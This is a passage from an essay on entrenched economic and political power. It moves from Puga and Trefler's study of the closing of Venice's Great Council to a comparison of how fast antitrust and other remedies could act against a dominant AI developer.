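A small group of Venetian families held power for about 500 years. In *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), Puga and Trefler argue that trade first opened Venice's politics and then helped a few rich merchants close them.

From the tenth century, trade with the eastern Mediterranean enriched many Venetian merchants. They used their wealth to limit the power of the doge, Venice's ruler, and in 1172 the city established a parliament, which became the Great Council. Poorer men could also make money in trade through a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor supplied the capital, a travelling merchant took the goods abroad, and they shared the profit, often three-quarters to the investor and a quarter to the merchant. After a few good voyages, a merchant who had started with no capital could become an investor himself.

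This made the richest families' position insecure. Puga and Trefler collected the names of 8,178 members elected to the Great Council between 1261 and 1296, and found that the most powerful families were losing seats to newcomers. From 1297 to 1323 a series of laws made membership hereditary.

At the start of the closure, the council grew to over 1,000 members as the old families admitted many of the newly rich. In Puga and Trefler's model, trade kept producing wealthy outsiders who might lead a revolt, so it was safer to give the richest of them seats and then exclude everyone else. The enlarged council could then reserve the best trade for its own members.

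Hundreds of surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1073 to 1342 suggest that the restrictions worked. After the closure, the contract became a privilege of nobles, mainly the most powerful ones. Nobles also kept the state's galley convoys, the most profitable part of the trade, for themselves. Puga and Trefler traced 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599 and found that the families who dominated the galleys were also the best connected by marriage. The same families had dominated the council before 1297.

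The evidence on contracts and marriages is hard to reconcile with some historians' view that Venice's nobles governed for the good of the whole city and that the closure changed little. It is less certain that trade caused the closure, because Genoa also grew rich from Mediterranean trade and had nothing comparable until 1528. Venice's rulers were also a class of more than a thousand men who watched one another closely, which is very different from rule by one person or company.

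Venice's ruling families occasionally admitted new ones when they needed money or support in a war, but no domestic opposition ever removed them from power. Their council voted itself out of existence in May 1797, as Napoleon's army threatened the city. Venice soon passed to Austria, so its people lost their independence without gaining much say in their government.

### Which remedies could act in time

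| Case | How long it took | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Nearly 40 years for its share to halve | Rival steelmakers | A few firms dominated until the 1970s |
| Standard Oil | 21 years from the Sherman Act | Justice Department and courts | No clear change in prices, richer owners |
| AT&T's patents | 7 years from the suit | Justice Department, by settlement | More innovation outside telecommunications |
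| AT&T's break-up | 10 years from the suit | Justice Department, by settlement | More telecommunications patents, later mergers |
| I.G. Farben | 7 years from the occupation | Allied governments | Three large successors, more patents |
| Zaibatsu | Under 7 years | American occupation | Families lost control, looser groups formed |
| Venice's nobility | About 500 years | French army | Foreign rule |

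OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the chatbot business was four years old by late 2026. The federal suit against Standard Oil lasted longer than that. If the lead in AI models kept changing hands every seven weeks, it would change about 33 times during a suit as long as that one, and about 156 times in the 21 years between the Sherman Act and the 1911 judgment.

Slow courts do little harm while rivals can quickly overtake the leader. The government sued IBM for monopolising computers in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, by which time IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered in 1969. But if automated research gave one developer a decisive capability lead within months, as some researchers at Forethought think possible, rivals might be unable to overtake it, and a suit that began when the lead became obvious would finish years too late.

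New competitors are the fastest remedy for dominance in AI models, at least for now, because open models trail the best ones by only a few months. Competitors emerge much more slowly in chip manufacturing, where a new factory takes years to build and the skills to run it take longer to learn. Standard Oil's rivals could grow because someone found oil where Standard had no pipelines. A new way of making chips or training models might create a similar opening, but governments can't count on one.

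Officials can use merger control before a company becomes dominant. Since 1976, American companies have had to notify the government before completing large mergers, so officials can challenge Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face before it happens. Courts can also act quickly when they only have to stop something. A judge blocked the government's measures against Anthropic about a month after President Trump announced them. A court could also bar an AI company from cutting off rivals while a longer case continued. Neither method helps much against a company that gets ahead by building better models.

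Once a court or legislature had ordered it, compulsory licensing could work faster for AI than it did for telephones, because a trained model is a set of files that another company can copy in hours. Dividing a developer would also be easier than dividing United Shoe's single plant, because both halves could keep a complete copy of the model. But nobody can copy data centres, so a rival that received a model but could not get enough chips to run it would be like the telephone makers of 1956, who had Bell's patents but no access to Bell's customers. If the model could break into military networks, licensing it would also spread that ability, and no later court order could reverse that.

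Governments may not want to use these remedies even when they have time. American defence officials opposed separating AT&T from its factories in the 1950s and tried to stop the break-up in the 1980s. Clay protected German companies because he wanted Germany to recover. A government that saw itself in an AI race with another country would have a similar reason to protect its leading developer, and might keep doing so until the developer no longer needed protection.

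An occupying army can overrule such a government, but only after defeating it. If AI had given that government a decisive military advantage, no other country could defeat it. Legislatures therefore have the most influence before a company or government gets that far ahead. They could, for instance, pass a law requiring any developer that controls more than a set fraction of all computing power to share access to its own. Regulators would still have to enforce the law, but they would not have to spend years proving that the developer had become a monopoly.
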